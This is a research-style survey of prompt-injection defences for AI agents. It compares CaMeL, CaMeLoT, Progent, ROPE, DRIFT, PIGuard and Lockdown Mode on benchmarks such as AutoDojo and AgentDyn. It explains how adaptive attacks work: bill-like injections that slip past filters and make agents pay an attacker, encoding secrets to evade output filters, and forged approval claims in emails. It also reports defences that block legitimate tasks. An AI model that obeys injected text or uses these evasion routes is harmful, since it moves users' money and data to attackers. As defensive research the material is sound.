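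In OpenAI's analysis, an attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. This covers more attacks than the trifecta does, because an injected instruction to delete a folder or pay a stranger needs no private data and no leak. An agent that lacks one of the trifecta's three elements is protected against data theft but may still need rules on its other actions.

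The limit also has to cover everything that persists between sessions, because text saved from a hostile web page, as in CoSnitch, can reach a later session with access to the user's mail.

### Lockdown Mode

In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that removes most of the ways data can leave ChatGPT. OpenAI offered it first to organisations and began extending it to personal accounts in June. The company says most users do not need it.

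With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network. ChatGPT cannot retrieve images from the web or download files for analysis. Deep research and agent mode, which carry out long tasks with many web requests, are unavailable. Users cannot approve network access for code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor for documents and programs. OpenAI describes these limits as deterministic, meaning they do not depend on a model's judgement.

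The untrusted text remains. OpenAI warns that an instruction in a stored page or an uploaded file can still change ChatGPT's answer, and it does not guarantee that data cannot leak. Some ways out also remain open:

- Lockdown Mode does not affect Codex's network access.
- In workspaces that an organisation manages, it does not automatically turn off connected apps. The administrators choose which apps and actions to allow.
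- Memory, file uploads and the sharing of conversations continue to work.

Willison approves of the design because it acts on the last stage of a leak. It firmly limits browsing, but how well it protects connected apps depends on the administrator's choices.

### Checking the order of steps before a plan runs

The conditions in Progent's rules refer only to the arguments of one call. A rule that allows refunds of up to $50 does not limit how many refunds the agent gives, and it cannot require the agent to ask a manager first. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds a check for requirements about order to CaMeL. CaMeL's planning model writes the program in advance, so CaMeLoT can examine it before it runs.

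Their example is a security operations centre, a team that watches a company's computers for signs of attack. An agent there reads alerts and can isolate a computer from the network. The team's policy requires approval before any isolation. A user tells the agent to confirm any alert that concerns an important computer and then isolate that computer.

CaMeLoT first turns the program into a finite-state machine. Each state is a point in the program, and each transition is a possible next step. CaMeLoT also records which tools the program has already called on the way to each state, and whether the arguments come from a trusted source. A model checker, a program that tests every path through such a machine, then compares it with the rules. The rule for this example is

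AG( isolate ⇒ approval requested )

AG means "in every state on every path". The rule therefore forbids any path that reaches the isolation step without an earlier request for approval. A plan that translates the user's request directly would fail:

| State | Step | Approval requested earlier? | Does the rule hold here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the alert | No | Yes |
| 2 | Is the computer important? If not, go to state 5 | No | Yes |
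| 3 | Confirm the alert | No | Yes |
| 4 | Isolate the computer | No | No |
| 5 | End | No | Yes |

The model checker returns the path 1, 2, 3, 4 as a counterexample. CaMeLoT describes the path in plain language and asks the planning model for a repair, such as a request for approval between states 3 and 4. It then checks the new plan and repeats the process until a plan passes or it reaches a limit on attempts. Without CaMeLoT, CaMeL checks each call as the program runs, so it would have found the missing approval only after the agent had analysed the alert, which can take many steps.

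The rule checks that the agent requested approval, not that anyone granted it. The checker treats each tool as a black box and ignores branch conditions, so it cannot distinguish a plan that isolates the computer after a "yes" from one that isolates it after a "no". The isolation tool, or a monitor in front of it, still has to check the answer during the run.

That monitor could also enforce the order. In Schneider's terms, "no isolation without approval" is a safety property, so a monitor that remembers whether someone has given approval can stop the bad step. Checking the plan adds more for obligations, such as

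AG( open ticket ⇒ AF( resolve ticket or escalate it ) )

where AF means "eventually, on every path". This is not a safety property, so a monitor cannot enforce it, but a check on the whole plan can establish whether a closing step follows. It cannot ensure that the closing tool will work when the agent calls it.

Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for the operations centre and seven plans that each broke one rule. CaMeLoT rejected all seven plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. They expected this difference because they had chosen rules that CaMeL cannot easily express. In a further test, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans from four careless requests, including one in which a user short of time told the agent to skip the approval. CaMeLoT rejected all four plans. The requests were not prompt injections, but the result matters for attacks like Reprompt because a rule on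 the plan applies whoever wrote the prompt.

People can write the rules, or a model can derive some of them from the user's request. Because models often make mistakes in temporal logic, CaMeLoT has the model choose from ten fixed forms, such as "*b* only after *a*", and ordinary code then writes the formula. When Nikolaou and colleagues had models write formulas directly for 97 AgentDojo tasks, GPT-4.1 nano produced a fully valid set for 12 tasks and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 96. With the fixed forms, Haiku's rules were valid for all 97. A valid rule can still fail to match the request, and Haiku identified exactly the right set of consequential actions for 85 tasks.

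### What the plan check blocks by mistake

CaMeLoT rejects some safe plans because it ignores information that it cannot determine in advance. One of the seven rules, AF(isolate), requires every path to include an isolation step. For the request above, this rule would reject any plan that keeps the user's condition, because the path for an unimportant computer isolates nothing. An operator would have to restrict the rule to confirmed attacks, but the checker cannot currently use a branch's condition to do this.

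Loops cause a similar problem. CaMeLoT assumes a loop may repeat any number of times, including numbers that could never occur. Unless the checker excludes endless loops, a plan that opens a ticket, loops through a list of computers and then closes the ticket could fail the rule on closing tickets, because on one path the loop never ends.

CaMeLoT also treats data as untrusted whenever its source is unclear. For example, a calendar entry's description is trustworthy if the user wrote it, but CaMeLoT cannot determine the author before the agent reads the calendar, so it treats every description as untrusted.

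Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL and CaMeLoT on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks without any attacks.

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Completed under both | 42 |
| Completed only under CaMeL | 7 |
| Completed only under CaMeLoT | 9 |
| Blocked by both | 17 |
| Failed under both because the plan did not do the job | 22 |

With CaMeL alone, the agent completed 49 tasks. Requiring plans to pass CaMeLoT as well would have reduced that to 42. Six of the seven lost tasks were in the office workspace, which includes mail and calendars. The researchers had switched off repairs for rejected plans, apart from one attempt to replace code that CaMeLoT does not support, so the normal repair loop might recover some of the seven. They argue that a mistaken rejection does little harm because it often adds only one more round of planning, while a plan that fails halfway through has already used up tool and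 model calls. That is true when the planner can find an acceptable alternative, but a user whose task needs the suspect calendar entry gets no result.

### Fixed rules and judgements

All of these systems leave some decisions to a model or a person, although their descriptions often stress the fixed rules. The table separates these decisions from the ones that ordinary code makes.

| Control | What ordinary code decides | What a model or a person decides |
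|---|---|---|
| Progent | Whether a call matches the rules, and whether an update is an expansion | A model writes the task policy, and a person or a preset rule accepts expansions |
| CaMeLoT | Whether a plan breaks a rule | People write the standing rules, and a model writes the plan and some task rules |
| Codex network settings | Whether a domain or method is on the list | A developer chooses the list |
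| OpenAI's link check | Whether an independent index contains the exact address | The user decides about an address that is not in the index |
| Lockdown Mode | Which ChatGPT features are available | Administrators choose apps in managed workspaces, and users on personal accounts can turn the mode off |
| Safety training | Nothing | The model decides whether to refuse |

OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because safety training leads the model to refuse. Its link check, Safe Url, is for the remaining cases. Apps that ChatGPT builds in Canvas run in a sandbox that detects unexpected communications and asks for the user's consent.

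A fixed rule gives the same result however persuasive the attacker's text is, but a badly chosen list or policy will produce the same error every time.

### Approval by a person

Most of these designs ask the user when the rules don't settle whether to allow an action. This helps with tasks where untrusted text has to influence an action. If a user asks an agent to read an email and add any meeting in it to the calendar, the user can check whether the proposed entry makes sense. Narisetty and colleagues consider such tasks the deepest open problem for these defences, because asking the user gives the attacker a person to deceive and tires that person with requests.

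A person who receives many harmless requests can get into the habit of approving without reading. If one request in a thousand came from an attack, someone who approved everything would be right 999 times and would have no reason to change. OpenAI rejected a strict list of trusted sites partly for this reason. Neither OpenAI nor Narisetty and colleagues measure the habit, but the latter recommend that tests of these defences count how often each one asks the user for approval.

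In Shi and colleagues' experiments on AgentDojo, only 6% of Progent's policy updates were expansions that needed approval. The attack success rate was 1.0% when the software accepted all of them and 0% with an ideal reviewer, so a real person would probably have made little difference in that test. This was because the policy model rarely proposed a rule that helped the attacker. The approver could matter much more against a better attack. If the model proposed such a rule in half of all cases and the user approved nine out of ten, the attacker would succeed 45% of the time, even if the solver correctly flagged every expansion.

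Designers can reduce the number of approval requests. Progent, for example, can automatically approve expansions for tools that read only trusted local data and ask about the rest. Designers can also make each request easier to judge. OpenAI's link check can show the user the information that the link would send and ask for confirmation, which is more useful than a general warning about risk. However, a user would not recognise a password in encoded text, such as the stolen data in CoSnitch.

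Another option is to block an action without letting the user approve it. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode does this for network access by code in Canvas, so a tired or misled user cannot grant that access while the mode is on. But users of personal accounts can turn the mode off for a single chat from a label beside the input box. Someone who does this whenever a feature is missing is acting like someone who approves every request, and a single click restores all the features the mode had turned off in that chat.

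## Which defences held in tests

An attacker cannot persuade a fixed rule, so a system-level defence should survive an adaptive attack better than a filter. Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have mostly assumed this. The published results for CaMeL, FIDES and Progent come largely from static attacks, and filters also looked strong against static attacks until Nasr and colleagues searched for texts that beat them. Some developers, including Progent's, have attacked their own systems adaptively. Narisetty and colleagues do not predict that these systems would fail, but they found no independent adaptive test that covered the whole group.

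AutoDojo, the benchmark by Ma and colleagues, fills part of this gap by running the same adaptive attacker against filters and system-level defences.

### An attacker that learns only from its successes

AutoDojo tests ten defences. Spotlighting and Reminder, which puts a warning in front of every tool result, change only the prompt. PromptGuard, PIGuard, Protect AI's detector and DataFilter are input-side filters that remove suspicious text from tool results. The other four, Progent, CaMeL, DRIFT and ROPE, are system-level.

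DRIFT has a language model use only the user's request to write the expected sequence of tool calls and a checklist for their arguments. Another component reads each tool result and deletes any sentence it identifies as an instruction. *MetaPI* (2026), another benchmark, notes that this component lets the text through when it fails.

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) restricts where the arguments of consequential calls may come from. A language model that reads only trusted input, mainly the user's request, decides which sources may supply each sensitive argument. Before each call, ordinary code checks that the argument's value appears in one of those sources. These sources can include the request, messages from an authenticated sender whom the user named, and protected records such as a bank's log of past payments. In the mailbox example, the attacker's web address appears only in the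 attacker's email, so ROPE would block the fetch if the operator had classed fetches as calls that send data out. ROPE does not fix the order of calls, so an agent can add steps as it learns more. It does not cover side channels or misleading answers to the user.

The attacker in AutoDojo can plant text in places the agent will read, such as a bill or a hotel review, and has a fixed goal. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the text in a loop:

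1. It receives a ranked list of earlier injections, with the number of times each one succeeded.
2. It suggests why some worked and what kind of defence might be active, then writes a new injection.
3. AutoDojo runs the agent on the user requests that lead it to read that text, counts the successes and adds the result to the list.

AutoDojo keeps the best new text after six rounds. The attacker isn't told which defence is running and has no access to a filter's score or the agent's reasoning. Ma and colleagues let the attacker count successes because a thief can count the payments that arrive. Nasr and colleagues gave their search more attempts and access to the filter's score.

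The main tests used 57 user tasks from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel settings, which gave 389 attack cases. Ma and colleagues left out the office workspace because, in early trials, the agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of its cases. The results therefore do not cover the setting closest to the mailbox example.

### Ten defences on five models

On GPT-4o-mini, the search raised the attack success rate from 0.0% to 28.0% against PIGuard, from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter, and from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI. PIGuard's 28.0% is an average of 56.3% in banking, 15.2% in Slack and 8.6% in travel, so an operator of a banking assistant would have faced about twice the average rate.

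One of the banking cases shows how the search got past PIGuard. A user asks the agent to pay December's bill, which the attacker controls. The static injection is a block of commands to the agent. PIGuard scores each sentence separately and deletes almost the whole block, leaving the agent nothing to act on. The new injection reads like a bill, with an amount due, an account number and a notice that the payment details have changed. No sentence in it gives the agent an order, so PIGuard passes all of it. The agent pays the attacker and tells the user the bill is settled. A human clerk who did not know the supplier's real account number might have done the same.

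DRIFT's attack success rate rose from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini and at least doubled on the other four models. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the language model that DRIFT uses to judge instructions during the run, which makes part of DRIFT a filter. CaMeL's rate rose only on Claude Haiku 4.5, from 0.3% to 0.5%, which is one more successful attack in 389 cases. The table gives the adaptive attack success rate and then the clean utility for four configurations.

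| Model | No defence | PIGuard | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.4%, 66.7% | 28.0%, 43.9% | 7.7%, 63.2% | 0.0%, 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8.7%, 77.2% | 5.1%, 47.4% | 1.5%, 73.7% | 1.8%, 52.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.7%, 63.2% | 4.6%, 33.3% | 3.6%, 57.9% | 0.3%, 28.1% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 16.5%, 89.5% | 10.5%, 45.6% | 4.6%, 78.9% | 0.5%, 38.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8%, 70.2% | 0.8%, 47.4% | 0.5%, 63.2% | 0.5%, 40.4% |

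Ma and colleagues call CaMeL the most effective defence overall. It also lowered clean utility the most on every model except GPT-5.4-mini, where PIGuard lowered it more. On GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 38 of the 57 ordinary tasks without a defence and 15 with CaMeL.

All successful attacks against CaMeL were in the travel setting, and some may not have been real hijackings. According to Garby and colleagues, AgentDojo can count a travel attack as successful when the agent merely quotes a hotel review word for word.

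A defence is worth less when the model already resists the attack. Without a defence, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell to the attack in 7 of 389 cases. CaMeL reduced that to 2 but lowered clean utility by 30 points. Preventing those five cases could still matter if an attacker can try many times and each success would move money.

Ma and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and a single task is worth about 1.8 points of clean utility. GPT-5.4-mini's clean utility rose from 77.2% to 84.2% with PromptGuard, but PromptGuard only deletes text, so the gain was probably due to chance. Other gaps of this size could be too. On GPT-4o-mini, for example, clean utility fell by 3.5 points with Progent and 7.1 with ROPE, a difference too small to rank them. PIGuard's loss of 23 points and CaMeL's of 40 are much less likely to be due to chance.

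The adaptive rates are also not upper limits, for several reasons:

- AutoDojo must return a newly written text, even if an old one worked better. Against weak defences, the blunt static attack sometimes does better than a subtle one. On GPT-4o-mini without a defence, for example, the static attack succeeded 58.6% of the time and the adaptive one 52.4%. A real attacker would use whichever worked.
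- To save money, Ma and colleagues ran the search against versions of Progent and DRIFT that used a cheaper helper model, then measured the results on versions that used GPT-4o. An attacker who practised on the final version might do better.
- More rounds helped a little. PIGuard's rate on GPT-4o-mini was 26.0% after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve.
- When Ma and colleagues gave two rival attacks, which train an attacking model by reinforcement learning, their full published training budgets, AutoDojo was still the strongest attack against eight defences but not against all ten.

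More information did not always help the attacker. When Ma and colleagues gave the writer PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure, overall success fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The writer produced texts that passed the filter but no longer persuaded the agent. Six rounds may be too few to find texts that do both, so this result is consistent with the finding by Nasr and colleagues that feedback makes a search effective.

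PIGuard did not hold up on a stronger model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, either. Without any defence, the static attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. Adding PIGuard reduced that to 0.0% but lowered clean utility from 89.5% to 54.4%. The adaptive search then succeeded in 8.2% of all cases and 13.2% of banking cases, more than the static attack had achieved with no filter.

### Requests that leave the action to outside text

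Ma and colleagues sorted the user tasks by how much each one depends on material the agent reads. Some specify everything, such as a change of address with the new address written out. Others name the action but leave a detail open, such as a request to pay a bill stored in a file. A few leave the action itself open, such as a request to do everything on a to-do list at a given web address. The table gives adaptive success rates on GPT-4o-mini.

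| Defence | Request specifies everything | Request leaves details open | Request leaves the action open |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| PIGuard | 17.3% | 31.1% | 54.2% |
| Protect AI | 3.9% | 18.5% | 45.8% |
| DataFilter | 20.5% | 38.2% | 54.2% |
| Progent | 3.1% | 10.1% | 8.3% |
| DRIFT | 3.9% | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| ROPE | 3.1% | 4.6% | 8.3% |

Filters do worst in the last column because the attacker no longer has to write anything that looks out of place. A to-do list consists of commands the user wants the agent to follow, and the attacker adds one of their own. A filter that deletes commands makes the user's task fail, while one that leaves them in lets the attacker's item through. Training the filter on more attacks would not fix this, because the harmful and harmless items can have the same wording and differ only in who wrote them.

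The system-level defences avoid the problem partly by refusing such tasks. Progent and DRIFT derive their permissions or plans from the user's request, and a request to work through a list often justifies only read access. An injected payment is then outside the policy, but so is a payment the user put on the list.

The last column covers only four tasks and 24 attack cases, so its figures are rough. Ma and colleagues repeated the analysis on a second benchmark, AgentDyn, which has twelve such tasks and 114 cases. In its GitHub and shopping settings, attacks again succeeded most often on open-ended requests. The daily-life setting showed no such pattern, and without a defence, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded more than 66% of the time for every type of request. Ma and colleagues suggest that the agent there takes similar steps whatever the user asks, so it always reads the attacker's text.

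### Tasks that no one can plan in advance

AgentDojo makes defences that rely on a plan look better than they are. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks in which the agent has to change its plan after reading something. In the rest, the agent can work out the sequence of calls from the request alone. AgentDojo also contains few harmless instructions from third parties, so a filter can do well by removing every instruction it finds.

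AgentDyn has 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, with 560 attack cases. Tasks average 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and the agent has more tools to choose from. Every task requires replanning and includes at least one outside instruction that the agent needs to follow, such as a request on a checkout page to log in first. Li and colleagues tested ten defences with a static attack and concluded that almost all either let too many attacks through or blocked too much ordinary work.

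Ma and colleagues then ran their adaptive attack on AgentDyn. The table shows how many of 60 ordinary tasks the agents completed when not under attack.

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 22 |
| DataFilter | 25 | 20 |
| PIGuard | 15 | 3 |
| Protect AI | 1 | 1 |
| Progent | 4 | 1 |
| DRIFT | 11 | 11 |
| ROPE | 26 | 15 |

Progent's result changed most. With Progent, GPT-4o-mini completed two fewer of the 57 tasks on AgentDojo, but 24 fewer of the 60 here. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to the difficulty of writing accurate permissions for an agent with many tools. Progent also did not add much security, as the static attack still succeeded 15.2% of the time on GPT-4o-mini. DataFilter kept most of the utility but let through 36.6% of adaptive attacks.

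Li and colleagues report that CaMeL had zero utility and zero attack success on every model. This is not a successful defence, because an agent that completes no tasks also completes none for the attacker. The design may not be entirely at fault, because CaMeL needs policies written for each setting, which is why Ma and colleagues did not run it on AgentDyn.

ROPE had the best combination of security and utility. Adaptive attacks succeeded 2.9% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, though Gemini 2.5 Flash completed about a third fewer tasks with the defence. For GPT-4o-mini, the ROPE paper reports an overall attack success rate of 0.3% and clean utility of 36.7%, while the AutoDojo tests found a static attack success rate of 2.1% and clean utility of 43.3%. The two papers may have used different versions or settings. They share their lead author and three others, two of whom also worked on PIGuard,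 DRIFT and AgentDyn. PIGuard and DRIFT did badly, so there is no sign of general favouritism, but ROPE still needs a test by people who did not build it.

### What CaMeL's policies add

Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies on and off to measure how much protection the policies add beyond its isolated planning model. They used AgentDojo's banking setting, with 16 user tasks and nine attacks on each, and repeated every run three times. Some of CaMeL's attack runs did not finish, so the totals in the table differ.

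| Measure | Model | Policies off | Policies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Ordinary tasks completed | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Attacks that succeeded | GPT-5.2 | 1 of 240 | 0 of 231 |
| Attacks that succeeded | MiMo-v2.5 | 4 of 382 | 0 of 357 |

Isolating the planning model stopped most of the attacks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool call that would not normally appear in a plan written from the user's request. Turning on the policies stopped the few remaining attacks but cut the number of completed tasks by almost half.

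This comparison probably understates how much the policies help. It used AgentDojo's fixed attacks. An attacker who rewrites a bill to look genuine tries to change an argument in a call that the user did request, and CaMeL without policies doesn't check that argument. The utility loss is also uncertain, since 16 tasks is a small sample and the 95% confidence intervals for the two settings overlap. Still, Garby and colleagues cite a similar loss for TypeGuard, a system written in Haskell. It completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without policies and 8 with them, and CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

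Two of the successful attacks should have been impossible under the two-model design. In both, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that went through the file and had a branch for each tool. The plan therefore contained every call an attacker could want, and the file's contents determined which ones ran.

Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, in the LLMbda language. Randori writes its plan before it reads any outside data, and in that plan it can mark a particular piece of untrusted data as acceptable for a particular use, such as the payee in a bill. With its label checks always on, Randori completed 36 of 48 ordinary tasks using GPT-5.2. Removing the ability to make such exceptions reduced the number of completed tasks from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5.

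Attacks succeeded in 2 of Randori's 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Randori blocked this attack when it could not make exceptions, but it would also have blocked a legitimate payment. Garby and colleagues regard such cases as a limit of any defence based on labels. A label can record that an instruction came from a file, but the user had told the agent to follow the file's instructions. CaMeL's threat model excludes the same case.

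### Progent on a small open model

After their warning, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model they ran themselves. They used eight user tasks from each of AgentDojo's banking, Slack and workspace settings, with every attack in that setting, and repeated the experiment three times. The same model also wrote Progent's policies.

| Measure | No defence | Progent, static attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
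|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed during attacks | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Narisetty and colleagues wrote the adaptive attack by hand. It presented the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already authorised, to get the policy model to widen the agent's permissions. Success fell rather than rose. They suggest that the polite wording made the agent itself less likely to act, and that this outweighed any gain from fooling the policy model. The same thing happened with some of AutoDojo's subtle texts. The 2.6% could therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence.

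The workspace attacks never succeeded, even without a defence. The small model read the planted instruction to send out a security code but only answered the user's question about the calendar. The averages in the table include these zeros, so the average attack success rate without a defence would be higher if it covered only the other two settings. Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, because its policy model runs again after tool calls.

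The researchers work for LaunchSafe, a company that sells agent security tools, and describe the results as preliminary and not peer-reviewed. They did not test attacks optimised with access to the model's weights, or attacks that reach their goal using only calls the policy already allows. AutoDojo did not include attacks optimised with access to the weights either, and its attacker did not know which defence it faced.

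### An output filter that leaked nothing

AutoDojo's filters all read tool results, but a study of a filter on the model's answers reached a much more favourable conclusion. In April 2026, Deep, Emmons and colleagues reported in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* that this filter leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, while every defence that relied on the model eventually broke.

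The test used a chatbot with no tools, whose system prompt contained three secrets: an authentication token, a database ID and an escalation code. A second language model played the attacker, messaging the chatbot as its user. It sent ten messages per round, scored each reply by how much of the system prompt it revealed, and rewrote the messages whose replies scored highest. Both the chatbot and the attacker ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters switched off.

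None of the protected configurations failed completely within 25 rounds, so a developer who stopped testing then would have thought all of them fairly strong. In a longer campaign, screening the user's messages failed in round 39, written security rules in round 49 and delimiters around the user's text in round 84. A prompt that ranked the system's instructions above the user's lasted until round 247, and one that repeated the security rules at the end lasted until round 277.

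The successful filter was ordinary code that blocked any reply containing a piece of the system prompt, so it had the exact text of all three secrets before the attack began. Because it compared strings without using a model, the attacker's instructions could not change how it worked.

However, the researchers measured leaks in the same way the filter detected them. Their scoring program searched each reply for the three secrets, the chatbot's name and runs of at least seven words from the prompt. If the chatbot had written a secret backwards or put a space between its characters, the filter would have passed it and the scoring program would have recorded no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that replies that are in code or spell out a secret one character at a time can evade both checks. They also did not test attacks that build up over several messages, which an attacker would need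 in order to split a secret across replies.

The attacker had little reason to discover methods such as encoding the secret, because it kept the messages that raised its score and an encoded secret scored zero. The absence of leaks therefore shows that the filter ran on every reply, which Copilot's check in Reprompt apparently did not, and that it matched what it was supposed to match. But the result is weak evidence of how the filter would perform against an attacker who wants the information in any readable form.

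Deep and colleagues' headline claims also need some correction. They describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, which makes 30,000, not the 15,000 they claim, which fits the three runs of one configuration. When they combined all the other defences and removed the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted something, but the highest score was 0.10. A single complete secret scored 0.30, so no attack extracted a full secret. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tests of this kind, and the paper recommends the company's product.

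A filter like this is useful when the secret is long, fixed and known in advance, and should never appear in a reply. The six-digit code in the mailbox example isn't known in advance because it arrives in a later email. A developer could add codes from incoming mail to the filter's list, but the agent could still leak the code by opening one harmless page per digit. For fixed secrets such as access tokens, Deep and colleagues recommend leaving them out of the prompt and letting a separate service use them, which is safer than filtering.

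### The results side by side

Studies can use the same name for a defence but test quite different software. Ma and colleagues ran CaMeL with its developers' policies. In *MetaPI*, CaMeL's policy engine allows every tool call, so only the separate planning step provides any protection. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), which tests attacks that alter the user's own task, uses CaMeL with policies its researchers wrote for their own set of actions.

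Moving a defence to another kind of agent can also remove its benefit. *INFUSE* (2026) describes tests on an agent that types free-form shell commands, which lack the named arguments that Progent normally checks. The researchers adapted Progent and a CaMeL-style control to these commands, but neither measurably improved security, while a defence built into the model did. They limit this conclusion to their own adaptations.

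The table shows the AutoDojo results for GPT-4o-mini, followed by three results from other tests. An asterisk marks a figure that cannot be compared with the others in its column because the model, tasks, attacks or measure differed. Changes in utility are in percentage points, relative to the same agent without a defence unless the table gives another baseline.

| Defence | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Change in utility, AgentDojo | Change in utility, AgentDyn |
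|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | – | – |
| Reminder | 39.3% | 40.4% | +1.7 | −6.7 |
| Spotlighting | 51.7% | 46.8% | −7.1 | −10.0 |
| PromptGuard | 54.2% | 49.4% | −3.5 | −5.0 |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | −22.8 | −21.7 |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% | −19.3 | −45.0 |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | −1.8 | −5.0 |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | −3.5 | −40.0 |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | −17.6 | −28.4 |
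| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | −40.4 | No tasks completed* |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | −7.1 | −3.4 |
| CaMeL with policies, GPT-5.2, banking only | 0 of 231* | Not tested | −29.2 against CaMeL without policies* | Not tested |
| Progent, Qwen2.5-7B | 4.2%* | 2.6%* | −18.1, measured during attacks* | Not tested |
| Output-side filter on a chatbot, secrets known in advance | Not tested | 0%, verbatim leaks only* | Not reported | Not tested |

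## When a forged approval looks like a real one

In AutoDojo's tests, the injection that got past PIGuard read like an ordinary bill and contained no command for a filter to recognise. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that agents will face more attacks of this kind, because a false statement can mislead an agent as easily as a planted command. It also argues that an attacker can always supply a context in which a forbidden action looks proper, and that a rule strict enough to prevent this will block some proper actions too.

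### Five parameters in one email

The argument draws on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory that privacy depends on whether a flow of information suits its setting. For example, a patient's diagnosis can properly go to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. The theory describes each flow by five parameters, and *Privacy Conductor* (2026) summarizes it as saying that a flow is appropriate only if all five conform to the norms of the setting.

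In one of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's test scenarios, a department head called Michelle asks her assistant to summarise recent HR emails about training. One email asks her to confirm that her team attended a course. It adds that a colleague in compliance has already cleared her assistant to send such confirmations. The table describes the reply the email asks for.

| Parameter | Value in this reply | The assistant's evidence |
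|---|---|---|
| Sender | Michelle, through her assistant | It works in her mailbox |
| Receiver | The HR coordinator | The address on the email |
| Subject (whom the information concerns) | Michelle's team | The email |
| Information type | Attendance at a course | The email |
| Transmission principle (the condition that permits the flow) | Someone entitled to do so has approved such replies | Only the sender's claim |

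The reply is routine office work if the claim in the last row is true and improper if it is false. The other four rows are the same in both cases, so the attacker has to forge only the last row.

The theft of the security code in the mailbox example is easier to judge, because sending a login code to a stranger's server is improper even if an email claims the user approved it. A model can refuse that action without checking the claim, so forged approvals are most dangerous when they cover ordinary actions.

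### The proof and the step it leaves open

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian formalise the trade-off with two situations that look identical to the agent. In *w*⁺ the action is appropriate, and in *w*⁻ an attacker has made it look appropriate. The agent's observation *o* consists of the facts it has verified and the claims it has not, and *o* is the same in both situations. Let *p* be the probability that the agent acts after observing *o*. Then

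P(acts in *w*⁻) + P(refuses in *w*⁺) = *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

If a forged approval looks the same as a real one, an agent that acts on 30% of such approvals carries out 30% of the attacks and refuses 70% of the genuine requests. However often the agent acts, at least one of these two errors has a probability of 50% or more. An agent that always responds the same way to the same observation either carries out every attack or refuses every genuine request.

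The algebra is simple, so the argument depends on whether such a pair of situations exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that they have not proved this for every deployment, since the answer depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker can control and which norm applies. Their informal argument for expecting such pairs is that an attacker can invent contexts without limit, while each method of verification covers only some of them. They therefore expect the ambiguity to become more common as agents work with less supervision.

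A defender can avoid checking every story by letting the assistant answer such requests only if a list that Michelle controls permits it. The attacker's stories cannot add entries to that list. But if Michelle approved a reply in a phone call and never updated the list, the assistant would refuse a reply she wanted. A forged approval can still look like a real one, but the defender has chosen in advance to have the assistant err by refusing real approvals rather than accepting forged ones.

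The two errors may also do different amounts of harm. If one in a hundred such emails were forged, always replying would do less harm overall than always refusing, unless a wrong reply did more than 99 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. Always replying might be acceptable for confirming attendance at a course but not for a bank transfer. But the share of forgeries would probably rise once attackers learned that the agent always replied.

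### Filters and safety training on paired emails

In their first experiment, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a language model write pairs of business emails that were nearly identical in length, tone and topic. In the attack version, the user had asked only for a task such as a summary, and one clause in the email falsely claimed or implied that the assistant had permission to reply. In the harmless version, the user had authorised replies, and a neutral invitation to respond replaced that clause. Both versions mentioned an assistant so that the word alone would not reveal the attack, and neither contained phrases typical of prompt injection.

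Existing classifiers could not separate the two versions. Their AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random attack email higher than a random harmless one, ranged from 0.43 to 0.59, and guessing would score 0.5. A model trained with SecAlign sent replies when it should have held back more often than its base model did. SecAlign trains models to ignore commands in data, and these emails contain a false claim instead of a command, so there was little reason to expect the training to help, though this doesn't explain why it made the model worse.

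These results show that current defences are built to detect the wrong thing, but they do not test the impossibility argument. The emails in each pair differ in an identifiable clause, and none of the harmless ones truthfully reports an earlier approval. A classifier trained to flag claims of prior approval might do well on this collection, but in a real mailbox it would also flag every email in which a colleague truthfully mentioned an approval.

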